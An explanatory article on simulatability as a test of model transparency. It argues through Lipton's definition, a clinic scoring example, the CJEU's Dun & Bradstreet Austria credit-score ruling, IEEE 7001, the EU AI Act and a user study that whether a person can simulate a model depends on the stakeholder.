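# Simulatability as a test of model transparency, and how it depends on the stakeholder

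## What it means for a person to simulate a model

Simulatability is the degree to which a given person can work out a model's output for a given input, in reasonable time and without running the model. The term is used in research on interpretable machine learning, which studies how people can understand programs whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. A model here is a procedure that turns an input, such as a patient's record, into an output, such as a probability or a yes or no. Training on past cases sets the numbers inside the procedure, called parameters. Banks, hospitals and courts use such models in decisions about people, and critics ask that the models be transparent. Simulatability makes that request testable, because one can give a person the model and an input and check whether they reach the model's output.

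### Stepping through the calculation

The usual definition of simulatability comes from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), he complained that researchers called their models interpretable without saying what they meant, and he set out several possible meanings. Simulatability is the strictest of the three he grouped under transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in "reasonable" time, go through every calculation that leads to the prediction.

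Lipton admitted that "reasonable" is subjective, but he thought this mattered less than it seems, because human cognition is so limited that the ambiguity might span only several orders of magnitude. People could disagree about where to set the limit between a minute and a week, which differ by a factor of about ten thousand. A network with a billion parameters would exceed any limit in that range, because a person doing one multiplication per second without sleep would need more than thirty years to compute a single prediction.

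Decomposability, another of Lipton's levels of transparency, requires each input, parameter and calculation in a model to have an intuitive explanation. For example, one question in a medical model might pick out the patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, which is a weighted sum of the inputs, one can prove that training will settle on a unique solution. Lipton noted that nobody can guarantee in advance that training a deep neural network will work on a new problem.

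These properties come apart easily. Take a weighted sum of three columns labelled x1, x2 and x3, where nobody has recorded what the columns measure. Simulating it is a minute's work, yet no one can explain its parts. A weighted sum of five thousand well-labelled medical measurements has the opposite profile: every weight has a plain reading, and no one will add them all up by hand. (Even the plain reading can mislead. Lipton's example is the weight on flu vaccination in a model of flu risk, which may come out positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy or immune deficiency.)

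Lipton distinguished two subtypes of simulatability, one based on the total size of the model and the other on the length of a single computation. Decision trees show why the two differ. A decision tree is a branching series of questions that ends in an answer. A full tree of yes-or-no questions, twenty levels deep, has over a million possible endpoints, but any one case passes through only twenty questions. A clerk with a printed copy of the tree could follow one patient through it in a few minutes without knowing what the rest of it contained. In a linear model, size and computation length grow together because every weight enters every prediction.

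On either measure, the work depends on the size of the particular model, which is why Lipton denied that linear models, rule lists or decision trees are intrinsically interpretable. A neural network with three inputs, two hidden units and one output has eleven parameters, and anyone who can multiply, add and replace negative numbers with zero can run it on paper. A linear model with five hundred inputs needs five hundred multiplications. Lipton added that linear models often match the accuracy of deep networks only when given heavily processed inputs, and then they lose decomposability as well.

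### In the head, on paper and in principle

Whether a person can simulate a model depends partly on what aids they may use. The law and technology scholars Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas, in a 2018 passage quoted in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020), describe simulatability as practically executing a model "in one's mind", and object that it leaves open why the model behaves as it does. Executing a model mentally is a harder test than working through every calculation with pencil and paper. Most adults can add three small numbers in their heads, but they may need paper to keep track of twenty intermediate results, so the same model can fail the test without paper and pass with it.

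Also removing the time limit would make the test useless, because a person with endless paper and patience could run any program that a computer can, and every model would count as simulatable. The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys made a similar complaint about computer simulations, meaning programs that imitate a physical or social system (a different sense of "simulate" from a person's simulating a model). In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) called the suggestion that people could in principle work out everything in such a simulation without computers a "philosophical fantasy". He granted that the first versions of Thomas Schelling's model of segregation and John Conway's Game of Life were worked out by hand, but almost all present simulations are far beyond the unaided intellect, and he thought that what people can do in practice is what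 matters. The same is true of simulatability, and it is mainly the time limit that lets the definition distinguish simulatable models from others, however loosely Lipton worded it.

### Predicting the output

Lipton offered a criterion but no experiment. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability*, described tasks that researchers can give to ordinary people. In forward simulation, the person sees an input and an explanation, which may be the model itself, and has to give the model's output. The right answer is the model's output even when the model is wrong. A doctor who sees that a patient is healthy and answers "healthy" fails the task if the model outputs "ill".

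In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, an explanation and the output, and must say what would have to change for the model to give a specified different output. Doshi-Velez and Kim allow for variants. In a natural one, the experimenter names the change and the person predicts the new output. This version is easier to mark because each question has one right answer.

Both tasks loosen Lipton's criterion, because a person can predict a model well without performing its calculation. Recent usage is looser still. Corrêa de Araújo, de Almeida Maia and Pedrini (2025), in *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets*, describe simulatability as how easily a person predicts a model's outputs for new inputs from earlier outputs. The looser sense is attractive because it applies to models that no one could step through, but it also counts correct predictions that show little understanding.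 If a model outputs "no" in nine cases out of ten, someone who always predicts "no" will be right 90% of the time and may have understood nothing about it.

### A worked example

Suppose a clinic wants to phone the patients who are likely to miss their next appointment. From two years of its own database it has fitted a score with three items:

- 2 points for each appointment the patient missed in the past year
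- 3 points if the patient booked more than 30 days ahead
- minus 2 points if the patient kept an appointment in the past three months

The clinic gives each patient a score of *s* = 2*m* + 3*b* − 2*k*, where *m* is the number of missed appointments, *b* is 1 if the patient booked early and 0 if not, and *k* is 1 if the patient kept a recent appointment and 0 if not. It phones everyone who scores 6 or more.

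Ana has an appointment next week, which she booked 40 days ahead, so *b* = 1. In the past year she failed to turn up once and cancelled once on the morning of the visit. Staff record a same-day cancellation as a missed appointment because the slot stays empty either way, so *m* = 2. Last month she kept an appointment at the clinic's branch across town, but the branch keeps its records on paper and nobody has ever typed them into the database, so *k* = 0. Her score is 4 + 3 − 0 = 7, and the clinic phones her.

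Three people hear Ana's account of her year and try to predict what the clinic will do. A statistician who helped fit the score knows the formula and the gaps in the database, but has never worked at the front desk and takes "missed" to mean not turning up. A nurse from the branch knows the formula and what staff count as missed, but assumes that the database covers the branch. A receptionist knows what staff count as missed and knows about the paper records, but believes that the score deducts 2 points once, however many appointments a patient misses.

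| Who computes | Missed appointments | Booked early | Kept a recent appointment | Total | Phone call? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic's computer | 2 × 2 = 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 | Yes |
| Statistician | 1 × 2 = 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 | No |
| Nurse | 2 × 2 = 4 | 3 | −2 | 5 | No |
| Receptionist | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 | No |

All three arrive at 5 and predict no call, so a researcher who recorded only their answers could not tell them apart. But each of them needs to learn something different. It is convenient to sort what they lack into three kinds of knowledge:

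- **Knowledge of the situation** is knowing the field, the case at hand and what the inputs stand for in the world. The statistician lacks it.
- **Knowledge of the data** is knowing what the model was trained on, how people gathered it and what it leaves out. The nurse lacks it.
- **Knowledge of the algorithm** is knowing the procedure and the learned numbers that turn an input into an output. The receptionist lacks it.

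These categories overlap. The rule about same-day cancellations could also go under data, since it is a fact about how staff fill in the database. Published work draws the divisions differently. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) separates knowledge of machine learning, of the data domain and of "milieus", the settings in which people deal with the system. *Contextual Trust* (Kearns, 2022) summarises the philosopher Kathleen Creel's account, which distinguishes transparency about the algorithm, about the code that implements it, and about a particular run on particular hardware and data.

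In Lipton's definition, the person starts with the input and the parameters. The statistician and the nurse would then both succeed, since given *m* = 2, *b* = 1 and *k* = 0 they would get 7. Only the receptionist, who has the right numbers but combines them wrongly, would still fail. A person also needs to know the situation and the data when they start from a real case rather than a row of numbers, as patients, nurses and judges usually do.

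The receptionist's mistake also shows why the choice of test cases matters. The wrong rule and the right rule give the same total for any patient with at most one missed appointment, so the receptionist would get full marks on a forward-simulation test made up of such patients. A counterfactual question about Ana would expose the mistake. If she had missed one appointment instead of two, her score would have been 5 and the clinic would not have phoned, but the receptionist expects no difference. Ana could also put the question in Doshi-Velez and Kim's original form and ask what would have spared her the call. Missing one fewer appointment, booking within 30 days, or having recently visited the main building would each have been enough.

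### Transparent to whom

All three people failed to simulate the same score, even though it was short enough to print on a card and each of them knew most of what there was to know. This is the main reason to treat transparency as a relation between a model and a person rather than a property of the model alone.

Humphreys defined a process as epistemically opaque relative to an agent X at a time *t* if and only if some epistemically relevant element of it is unknown to X at *t*. Roughly, an element is relevant if it bears on knowing or justifying the result. The clinic's score might be opaque to the receptionist until a colleague explains how missed appointments add up. Humphreys used a stronger term, essential opacity, for processes whose relevant elements X could never all know, given the kind of being X is. If every multiplication counts as relevant, a network with a billion parameters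 is essentially opaque to people.

Humphreys had scientific computing in mind. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) applies the idea to machine learning, using a loan application as the example. It argues that different stakeholders (anyone who builds, runs, uses, checks or is affected by a model) need to know different relevant elements.

Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects to that reading, arguing that Humphreys never made clear which elements of a process are relevant. If they are large steps, scientists can often know them all, and the process is not opaque. If they are single additions, it is doubtful that each one matters. If the answer depends on what the agent is investigating, opacity depends on arbitrary interests. Beisbart discusses a repair by Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, close to Lipton's criterion, on which a computation is opaque when people cannot check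 its correctness by hand. Beisbart finds this too narrow, and prefers to say that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its results arise.

The objection has force against a general theory of opacity. It is weaker against simulatability, because the task determines what is relevant, namely whatever the person needs to get from this case to this output. For Ana's case, the list of what the person needs is short and can be written down.

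Zhou and Danks (2020), in *Different “Intelligibility” for Different Folks*, accept the dependence on interests that worries Beisbart. Intelligibility, they argue, is not a property of models in isolation and has value only so far as it helps people reach their goals. They sort people by goal into three groups:

- Affectees, whom the system affects but who do not operate it, can at most change the inputs. They need to know which differences in the input would have made a difference to the output.
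- Users need to know what the system is for and under what conditions it works.
- Engineers, who want to change the system, need to know the internal process that produces the output.

An Affectee needs something close to counterfactual simulation, while an Engineer needs something closer to Lipton's step-by-step calculation. Zhou and Danks stress that a person can have the first ability without the second. Someone may know that a system returns *x*² − *y*² without knowing whether it squares and subtracts or multiplies (*x* − *y*) by (*x* + *y*). Zhou and Danks therefore think that even a deep network can be intelligible to an Affectee, through test queries, but almost never to an Engineer.

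The person's background also affects how much they can take in at once. Doshi-Velez and Kim call the units into which people group information "cognitive chunks". A clinician may group autism and ADHD together as developmental diseases, while a layperson must remember them as two separate items. Doshi-Velez and Kim also suggest that experts may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms what they know to a smaller, more opaque one. What counts as "reasonable" time in Lipton's definition depends on the job, since a nurse at a bedside has moments to follow an explanation, while a scientist may have days. Doshi-Velez and Kim offered their ideas as hypotheses to test in experiments.

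### Lists of transparent models

Survey writers often treat some types of model as transparent in themselves instead. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, call a model transparent if it is understandable by itself. They name six families that can qualify: linear and logistic regression, decision trees, k-nearest neighbours (which classifies a case by a vote among the most similar known cases), rule-based learners, generalised additive models (which add up one curve per input) and Bayesian models. They exclude tree ensembles, support vector machines and neural networks. Belle and Papantonis (2020), in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, report much the same division as a convention, but note that the distinction is not really binary.

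Such lists can be useful in practice. A hospital choosing a model cannot test every nurse and patient who will deal with it, but it does know what type of model it is buying. Most decision trees in use are probably easier to follow than most neural networks in use.

Still, the lists disagree about support vector machines, which *Explainable AI* (2021) counts as transparent and the other two surveys count as opaque. A support vector machine can be a weighted sum with a threshold, or it can compare each new case with hundreds of stored ones through a nonlinear formula, and a person could plausibly work out only the first by hand.

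The surveys also attach conditions that concede much of Lipton's point. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues require a regression to stay small and to use variables that its users understand. They exclude very long rule lists from the simulatable models but include a neural network with a single unit. They also say that a regression may count as transparent or as needing further explanation, depending on who has to interpret it. They disagree with Lipton, however, in treating every simulatable model as decomposable too. The weighted sum of three unlabelled columns is a counterexample, at least under his definitions.

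The intrinsic view is right only in that a model's size and the length of its computation limit what anyone can do with it by hand. No one can work through a billion multiplications, however much they know. Within that limit, whether a person can simulate a model depends on what they know. Beisbart sensibly suggests that when no one says to whom a model is opaque, we read "opaque" as opaque to a human being, or a scientist, of average ability. On that reading, a list of transparent model types is a set of predictions about average people. For instance, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues say that a person with no mathematical background can work out a decision tree's prediction unaided. That may well be true of small trees, but finding out takes an experiment with people.

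## A refused phone contract and the people around one credit score

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as not creditworthy. She wanted to know how the firm had reached that rating. Her case went through a data protection authority and two Austrian courts, and led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22, 27 February 2025).

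The judges had to decide what a person must learn about a score before she can dispute it, and how much of that a company may keep secret, though they did not use the word simulatability.

### An answer that pointed the wrong way

The woman, whom the judgment identifies only as CK, relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide this information. The firm challenged the order in the Federal Administrative Court, arguing that its method was a trade secret and that it owed CK no more than it had already told her.

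The firm had told CK her score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting" in calculating it. In October 2019 the court found that this did not let her understand how the firm had arrived at the score. The decision became final, but the City Council of Vienna, which had to enforce it, declined because it considered that the firm had done enough, although the firm had added nothing since the ruling. CK then went to the Administrative Court of Vienna, which saw clear signs that the firm's information was wrong. According to that information, CK had very good credit standing, yet she had been refused the contract on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month.

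The firm's answer failed badly as a basis for forward simulation, because anyone who used it to predict the outcome would have predicted a contract.

Even a truthful statement about equal weighting would have told CK very little. Suppose a firm gives an applicant between 0 and 100 points each for date of birth, address and sex, and averages the three. Its client refuses anyone below 50. An applicant who gets 70 for her date of birth, 10 for her address and 40 for her sex scores (70 + 10 + 40) / 3 = 40, and the client refuses her. If the firm's table gave the same address 70 points, she would score 60 and get the contract. The weights are equal in both cases, but the outcome depends on how the table turns an address into points, which someone who knows only the weights can't see.

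The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the firm had to disclose. The expert's minimum list had four items:

- the personal data about CK that went into each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula that produced the score
- the value that the firm assigned to CK on each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

This is close to the input and parameters that a person starts with under Lipton's definition. To check the rest, the expert also wanted a list of scores that the firm had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. A firm could invent a formula that happened to fit CK's score, but a year of other scores would probably expose it. However, those scores belong to other people, who also have data protection rights.

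### Formulas, steps and different data

The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this CK could demand. The Court of Justice held that she has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A company cannot provide that explanation merely by sending a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The explanation must let her understand which of her personal data the company used, and the company must provide it even if the calculation is complex. The Court added that, for profiling of this kind, the Vienna court could accept information on how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

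The formula and the steps support forward simulation, since someone who has them, along with CK's data and enough skill, can work out her score. Information about different data supports counterfactual simulation. Both require knowing which data the company used, because nobody can predict the effect of an input they don't know about.

The Court objected to complex formulas as explanations for the person affected, which doesn't show that it preferred counterfactual simulation to forward simulation in general. It is an open question whether a company could satisfy the law with a formula as short as the clinic's three-item score, which a lay person might well understand. The Court also left the Vienna court to judge whether explaining how different data would have changed the result would be enough in CK's case.

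One counterfactual answer is also not enough to let the applicant simulate the model. In the invented example, the firm might tell her that an address in another district would have raised her score from 40 to 60. She still could not predict the effect of a third district, or of a date of birth ten years earlier. This may not matter much for the Court's purpose. The right to an explanation exists mainly so that people can put their point of view and contest the decision, and the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), stresses that the explanation must enable the person to challenge it. An applicant who learns that her address alone led to the refusal has something to contest, even if she cannot change where she lives.

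There is also a psychological argument for such answers. Preece, Harborne and colleagues warn in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* that an explanation highlighting plausible features can confirm what its reader already believed, unless it comes with counterfactual cases. Almost everyone would find "We looked at your address and your age" reasonable, but they would be less likely to accept "With the same age and a different address you would have got the contract" without question.

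The Court held that EU law does not allow an Austrian rule that generally denied people access to information whenever access would compromise a trade secret. Instead, a company that believes its information is a trade secret or contains other people's data must give it to the competent authority or court, which then weighs the interests in the individual case. The authority or court may therefore end up able to compute the score while CK cannot.

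Counterfactual answers reveal part of the secret themselves. Suppose a score adds up one value per factor, with 10 age bands, 50 postal districts and 2 sexes, and the firm tells an applicant her score and answers any question about a different input with a number. She needs 9 answers to learn the effect of every other age band, 49 for the districts and 1 for sex. After 59 answers she can work out the score for all 1,000 combinations. A firm that answers one or two such questions gives away little, but if it answers every question it has in effect published the model. (This holds only for scores that add up separate effects. If the effect of an address depended on age, she would need more answers.)

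### Six roles around the score

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, proposed a way of working out who needs to understand what. They describe six roles that a person or organisation can hold around a machine learning system:

- A creator builds the system or owns the rights in it.
- An operator gives the system its inputs and receives its outputs.
- An executor makes decisions that the outputs inform.
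- A decision subject is someone whom those decisions affect.
- A data subject is someone whose personal data went into training the system.
- An examiner audits or investigates it.

One of their examples, a loan application, is close to CK's case. Two terms are confusing here. The judgment calls the phone company a "mobile telephone operator", but an operator in this scheme is whoever runs the assessment. The GDPR calls CK a "data subject" because the firm processes her data, whereas Tomsett and colleagues call her the decision subject.

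The table applies the roles to CK's case, using the three kinds of knowledge that distinguished the statistician, the nurse and the receptionist. The judgment records what CK received and what authorities may demand, but not what staff at the two companies knew, so the entries for those staff are guesses based on ordinary practice.

| Role | Who holds it here | Knowledge of the situation | Knowledge of the data | Knowledge of the algorithm | What others withhold | Could they simulate the score? |
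|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creator | Dun & Bradstreet | The credit business, but not CK's life | Full | Full | Nothing | Yes |
| Operator | Phone company staff who request the assessment | The customer and the contract | Only what they enter | None | Formula and values | No |
| Executor | Phone company managers who decide which scores mean refusal | Their customers in general | Little | Only their own cut-off | Formula and values | No, but they can predict the decision from the score |
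| Decision subject | CK | Her own finances | Her own details, but not how the firm recorded them | "Equal weighting" | Formula, values and intervals | No |
| Data subject | People whose records helped to build the score, if any did | Their own lives | Possibly not even that the firm has their records | None | Nearly everything | No |
| Examiner | The data protection authority, the Vienna court and its expert | What is in the case file | Whatever they demand | Whatever they demand | Nothing they need, after the ruling | Yes, once they have the documents |

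The creator's row needs a qualification, because Dun & Bradstreet could presumably compute any score it liked and still gave CK information that pointed to the opposite outcome. The Court considered that there might be two results, one the firm communicated to CK and another, "actual" one behind the refusal. If so, the firm must explain the difference. Even a person who can simulate a model perfectly learns nothing from it about a decision that a different model produced.

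The executor's row shows two steps to predict. The firm turned CK's data into a score, and the phone company turned the score into a refusal. In their loan example, Tomsett and colleagues treat customer-facing staff as operators and senior employees as executors, because senior employees set the rule that the staff apply. A manager who knows the cut-off can predict every refusal from the scores without knowing how to compute them. CK would need to know both steps to predict from her own data whether she would get a contract.

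CK has a better claim to see her own data than her "No" suggests. The opening words of Article 15(1) give her access to the personal data the firm holds about her so that she can check it. The Court kept this right separate from the right to an explanation. If the firm had an old address for her, she could discover and correct it without learning anything about the formula.

Tomsett and colleagues expect examiners to put repeated "what-if" cases to a system to see how sensitive a decision is to its inputs. The table leaves out a difficulty with doing this after the event, which is that the system has to respond as it did when the decision was made. The firm assessed CK before October 2019, and the Court of Justice ruled in February 2025. An expert who tested the firm's current score would learn how that score works, which may not be how CK's worked. The request for scores from the months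 around CK's own avoids this problem if the firm has kept them.

People in these roles also have conflicting interests. CK wants to know what would have changed the result, while a lender may fear that applicants who know this will game the system. CK could check the firm's account against a list of scores, but the data subjects' privacy is a reason to withhold it. Tomsett and colleagues expected the system's owners to ultimately decide how transparent to make it to each role, and mentioned limiting transparency to protect intellectual property. For decisions like the one about CK, the Court of Justice has moved part of that choice from owners to authorities and courts.

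### Two people in one role

The City Council of Vienna and the Administrative Court of Vienna both had to judge whether the firm had told CK enough, so both were examiners. The council decided that it had, but the court disagreed. Their disagreement may have been purely legal, but it shows that a person's role does little to determine what they will make of the same information.

Tomsett and colleagues allow one person to hold several roles. Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) sort stakeholders into five classes in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, and add that novices and experts within a class may want different things. Suresh and colleagues, in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, object to deriving needs from roles at all. They argue that role schemes conflate what people know with what they need. A doctor and a patient can both count as "consumers" of a diagnostic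 model. Both can also be executors in Tomsett and colleagues' scheme, since the doctor decides what to recommend and the patient decides whether to go ahead. They would still need different explanations, because they know different amounts of medicine.

Suresh and colleagues also find a single scale from novice to expert inadequate, so they divide knowledge into three types. Formal knowledge is codified theory, which people acquire through long education. Instrumental knowledge is knowing how to apply theory, usually with tools, and people learn it by demonstration and practice. Personal knowledge comes from lived experience, includes a person's values, and is hard to write down.

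Each type of knowledge can occur in each of their three contexts: machine learning, the data domain and the general milieu. In credit scoring, the mathematics of fitting a score would be formal knowledge of machine learning, and being able to read a credit report would be instrumental knowledge of the data domain. An applicant's memory of her bank returning a payment by mistake would be personal knowledge of the same domain. The history of redlining, the practice of denying services to whole neighbourhoods, is one of their examples of formal knowledge of the milieu.

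Suppose the firm refuses two applicants because of the invented score and sends them the same letter, which says that an address in another district would have raised their score from 40 to 60. One was a loan officer for ten years and has seen scores with address bands before, so she guesses correctly that her neighbours would get the same 10 points for their addresses. The other has never read a credit report, but she knows that the post office renumbered her street last year and that the address in the letter now belongs to a different district. Although both are applicants and have read the same letter, the loan officer is better at predicting other people's scores, while the other applicant is better at predicting what will happen to her own score when the firm corrects its records.

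The distinction between knowledge of the situation, the data and the algorithm is still needed alongside this grid, because Suresh and colleagues mostly describe general competence, which a person carries from one system to the next. Simulating a particular model also requires access to specific facts. The expert in Vienna presumably understood scoring formulas very well but could not have computed CK's score without the firm's formula and values. CK lacked the formula too, and might not have been able to use it if she had received it.

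The judgment rightly treats trade secrets and intelligibility as separate problems. The ruling on trade secrets concerns access, which a court can order. The ruling on intelligibility concerns the person's competence to understand an explanation. The company has to write one that relies only on what the person already knows, because a court can't order them to know more.

Evidence from generative AI, meaning systems that produce text or images, suggests that access may be the larger part of the problem. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) compares end-users, policymakers and builders of these systems. Across 13 features, the gap between what people needed and what current practice provided averaged 35 points for end-users, 22 for policymakers and 17 for builders. Only 28% of end-users thought that current practices reflected their goals very well, against 53% of builders. Yet the three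 groups wanted broadly similar things, above all to assess how accurate a system is and how far to trust it. These findings are people's own judgements about generative AI, and participants did not have to predict an output. Still, the pattern fits CK's case, in which the person with the least influence over the score also had the least information about it.

### A standard with separate levels for each group

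Engineers have tried to turn such differences into requirements. IEEE, the professional association of electrical and electronics engineers, publishes a transparency standard, IEEE 7001-2021, whose final text is set out in *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (Winfield, Watson and colleagues, 2022). According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), the standard describes measurable, testable levels of transparency for each of five stakeholder groups. An assessor can use these levels to grade an existing system, and a buyer or developer can use them to specify a new one.

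The five groups are users, the general public and bystanders, safety certification agencies, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each group has its own levels, so a system can do well for one group and badly for another. For example, the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* reports that the simple event recorders in driverless cars showed investigators what had gone wrong in an accident but not why. A passenger might still have been content with such a car.

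The draft that preceded the standard graded transparency for users from 0 (none) to 5. At level 1, the user gets written information about how the system behaves, and at level 2, the user gets interactive training. At level 3, the user can ask why the system just did something and get a brief, immediate answer. At level 4, the user can ask what the system would do in a given situation. At level 5, the system explains itself continuously and adapts to what the user needs to know.

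Level 4 comes closest to simulation. A user who can ask "what would you do if...?" can get the answer to any forward or counterfactual question, one at a time. But asking the system means running it, and simulatability means predicting the answer without running it. The function is better seen as a way to learn to make those predictions. Someone who has asked a credit-scoring system fifty questions may be able to predict the next answer, or may have noticed no pattern at all. An assessor who confirms only that the function exists doesn't know whether users can predict the system's answers.

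In CK's case, level 4 would also serve the wrong person. The users would be the phone company's staff, who could enter a different address and see what happened to the score. CK would probably count as a member of the public and would have to rely on a helpful employee to ask her question for her.

### What the AI Act requires, and from when

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes a similar division between the people who use a system and the people it affects. It distinguishes providers, who develop AI systems, from deployers, who use them in their work. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, and the uses listed in its Annex III include credit assessment, as National Law Review notes. In a case like CK's, the credit firm would be the provider and the phone company the deployer, assuming the score counts as an AI system. Under the Act's definition, an AI system must infer how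 to generate its outputs, so a plain average with hand-picked weights might not qualify.

In the European Commission's text, *Article 13* requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply clear instructions that cover, among other things, the system's purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances that may create risks. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover its performance for particular groups of people and relevant information about the training data. Much of this is knowledge of the data. The phone company would learn how reliable the score is and for whom, which would help a manager choose a cut-off. It would not necessarily learn the formula, and Article 13 gives CK nothing directly.

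Under the European Commission's text of *Article 86*, people like CK can obtain from a deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of an Annex III system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This right applies if the decision was based on the system's output and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems for critical infrastructure are excluded. The duty to explain falls on the phone company, whereas CK pursued the credit firm under the GDPR.

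However, Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation, and the Court of Justice has interpreted the GDPR as giving this right for decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 would therefore probably matter most when a person makes the decision with the help of a score. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively, which would make the two rights similar.

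Neither article requires anyone to be able to predict an output. A deployer who can "interpret" a score of 40 knows what it means for the risk of non-payment, but may not know what would have made it 60.

Articles 13 and 86 were both due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main high-risk rules, including Article 13, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems covered by the product safety laws in Annex I. It did not move Article 86, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* dates to 2 August 2026. As of late 2026, only Article 86 of the two formally applies, so for sixteen months deployers may have to explain systems whose providers are not yet required to give them instructions.

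Article 86 may not help much in the meantime. The amendment also postponed the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, so a deployer could argue that the article's right to an explanation doesn't apply to any system before December 2027. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the postponed rules start to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. But a private company that keeps using an old credit score unchanged may never have to explain it under the AI Act, though the GDPR still applies.

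### Whether a relative criterion can certify anything

One objection is that a certificate is supposed to describe a product. If the same score is transparent to an actuary and opaque to CK, a regulator cannot certify it as "transparent" without misleading somebody, and the firm will invite the actuary to the test. People also learn, and firms revise their models, so a result from March may be wrong by June. An inspector could check much more easily whether the model belongs to an approved type, or whether its formula has fewer than ten terms.

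A standard can specify the stakeholder and the task. Regulators already certify some products this way. They call a medicine cap child-resistant when most of a panel of small children fail to open it and most of a panel of older adults succeed, so the property is relative to two groups of people. IEEE 7001 names the groups for transparency, but to certify simulatability, a standard would also have to specify what the people in a group must be able to do.

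For a credit score, such a requirement might involve testing adults with no training in statistics. They would receive a refusal letter with an explanation and have ten minutes to say, for each of ten changes to the applicant's data, whether the refusal would stand. At least 80% of them would have to get eight or more right.

How much the result meant would depend on the mix of changes and the size of the panel. If the refusal stood under eight of the ten changes, a participant could pass without reading the letter by always answering "it stands". If it stood under only five, that strategy would get five answers right, and someone who tossed a coin for every answer would pass about one time in eighteen. If 80 out of 100 people pass, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, and halving it takes a panel of 400. A firm would therefore have to do clearly better than 80% or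 pay for a large panel.

The certificate would then list a separate result for each type of stakeholder. CK's credit score might pass the simulatability test with a court's expert who has the full documents and an afternoon, but fail it with applicants who have a letter and ten minutes. The firm could advertise the expert's result, but it would have to say that the result came from an expert.

This answers the claim that a relative criterion cannot certify anything, though cost remains an objection. Panels are expensive, and a firm would need a new one after every significant revision. Having an inspector count the terms in a formula is cheaper and, for very small models, may give the same verdict. Differences between individuals are a harder problem. *Think About the Stakeholders First!* (2022), which is about automated decision systems, points out that people within one stakeholder group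 may differ over what meaningful transparency is. Even if 80% of a panel pass, CK might be like the 20% who do not. The GDPR gives her a right to an explanation that she can understand, so a certificate based on other applicants could be evidence in the firm's favour but could not settle her case.

Whoever writes the standard also gains power by choosing which stakeholder it names. The phone company and the credit firm would both be comfortable with a test on trained staff. Article 13 names deployers, so a provider could comply fully even if the people affected by the score could not predict anything about it.

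## Small models worked out by hand by a thousand people

An inspector who judges a model by the number of terms in its formula assumes that people can work out short formulas. Slack, Friedler and colleagues tested this assumption on 1,000 people in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019). Each participant worked out the output of three small models by hand, then said what each model would output if the input were slightly different.

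The first task is forward simulation and the second is counterfactual simulation. Slack and colleagues thought a defence attorney might need both. If a model gives a client a high risk score, the attorney may want to check the calculation and then argue about how much a small change in the client's record would have changed the score. They treated the two tasks as a minimum, so a model should not count as interpretable if people fail at them even in an artificial setting.

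### Arithmetic without a subject

The three models were a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network. A logistic regression adds up weighted inputs, converts the total into a number between 0 and 1, and outputs "yes" if that number is above 0.5. In a neural network, each node adds up weighted inputs, replaces a negative total with zero, and passes the result to the next layer of nodes.

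Slack and colleagues trained the models on invented data whose inputs were named only with letters, such as *a* and *b*, so participants could not draw on knowledge of a real situation. Knowing the data would not have helped either, because participants started from numbers they were given, as in Lipton's definition.

Participants received each algorithm as instructions. The decision tree was a flow chart. For the logistic regression, they filled in a worksheet. They multiplied each input by its printed weight, added up the products, added a constant, and put the total into a formula they could paste into Google's search bar. The neural network used the same kind of worksheet for every node, with one page per layer.

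In the second task, one input changed slightly. Participants could see their completed worksheets but got no new blanks to fill in. Slack and colleagues chose the cases so that half the correct answers were "yes" and the output changed in half of the pairs. Tossing a coin or always repeating the model's first output would therefore give the right answer 50% of the time.

The participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and had at least a high school education. Slack and colleagues analysed the responses of the 930 who solved a simple addition problem and said they had really tried. The models had two, three or five inputs. The original plan also included models with ten inputs, but a pilot study showed that these would take too long.

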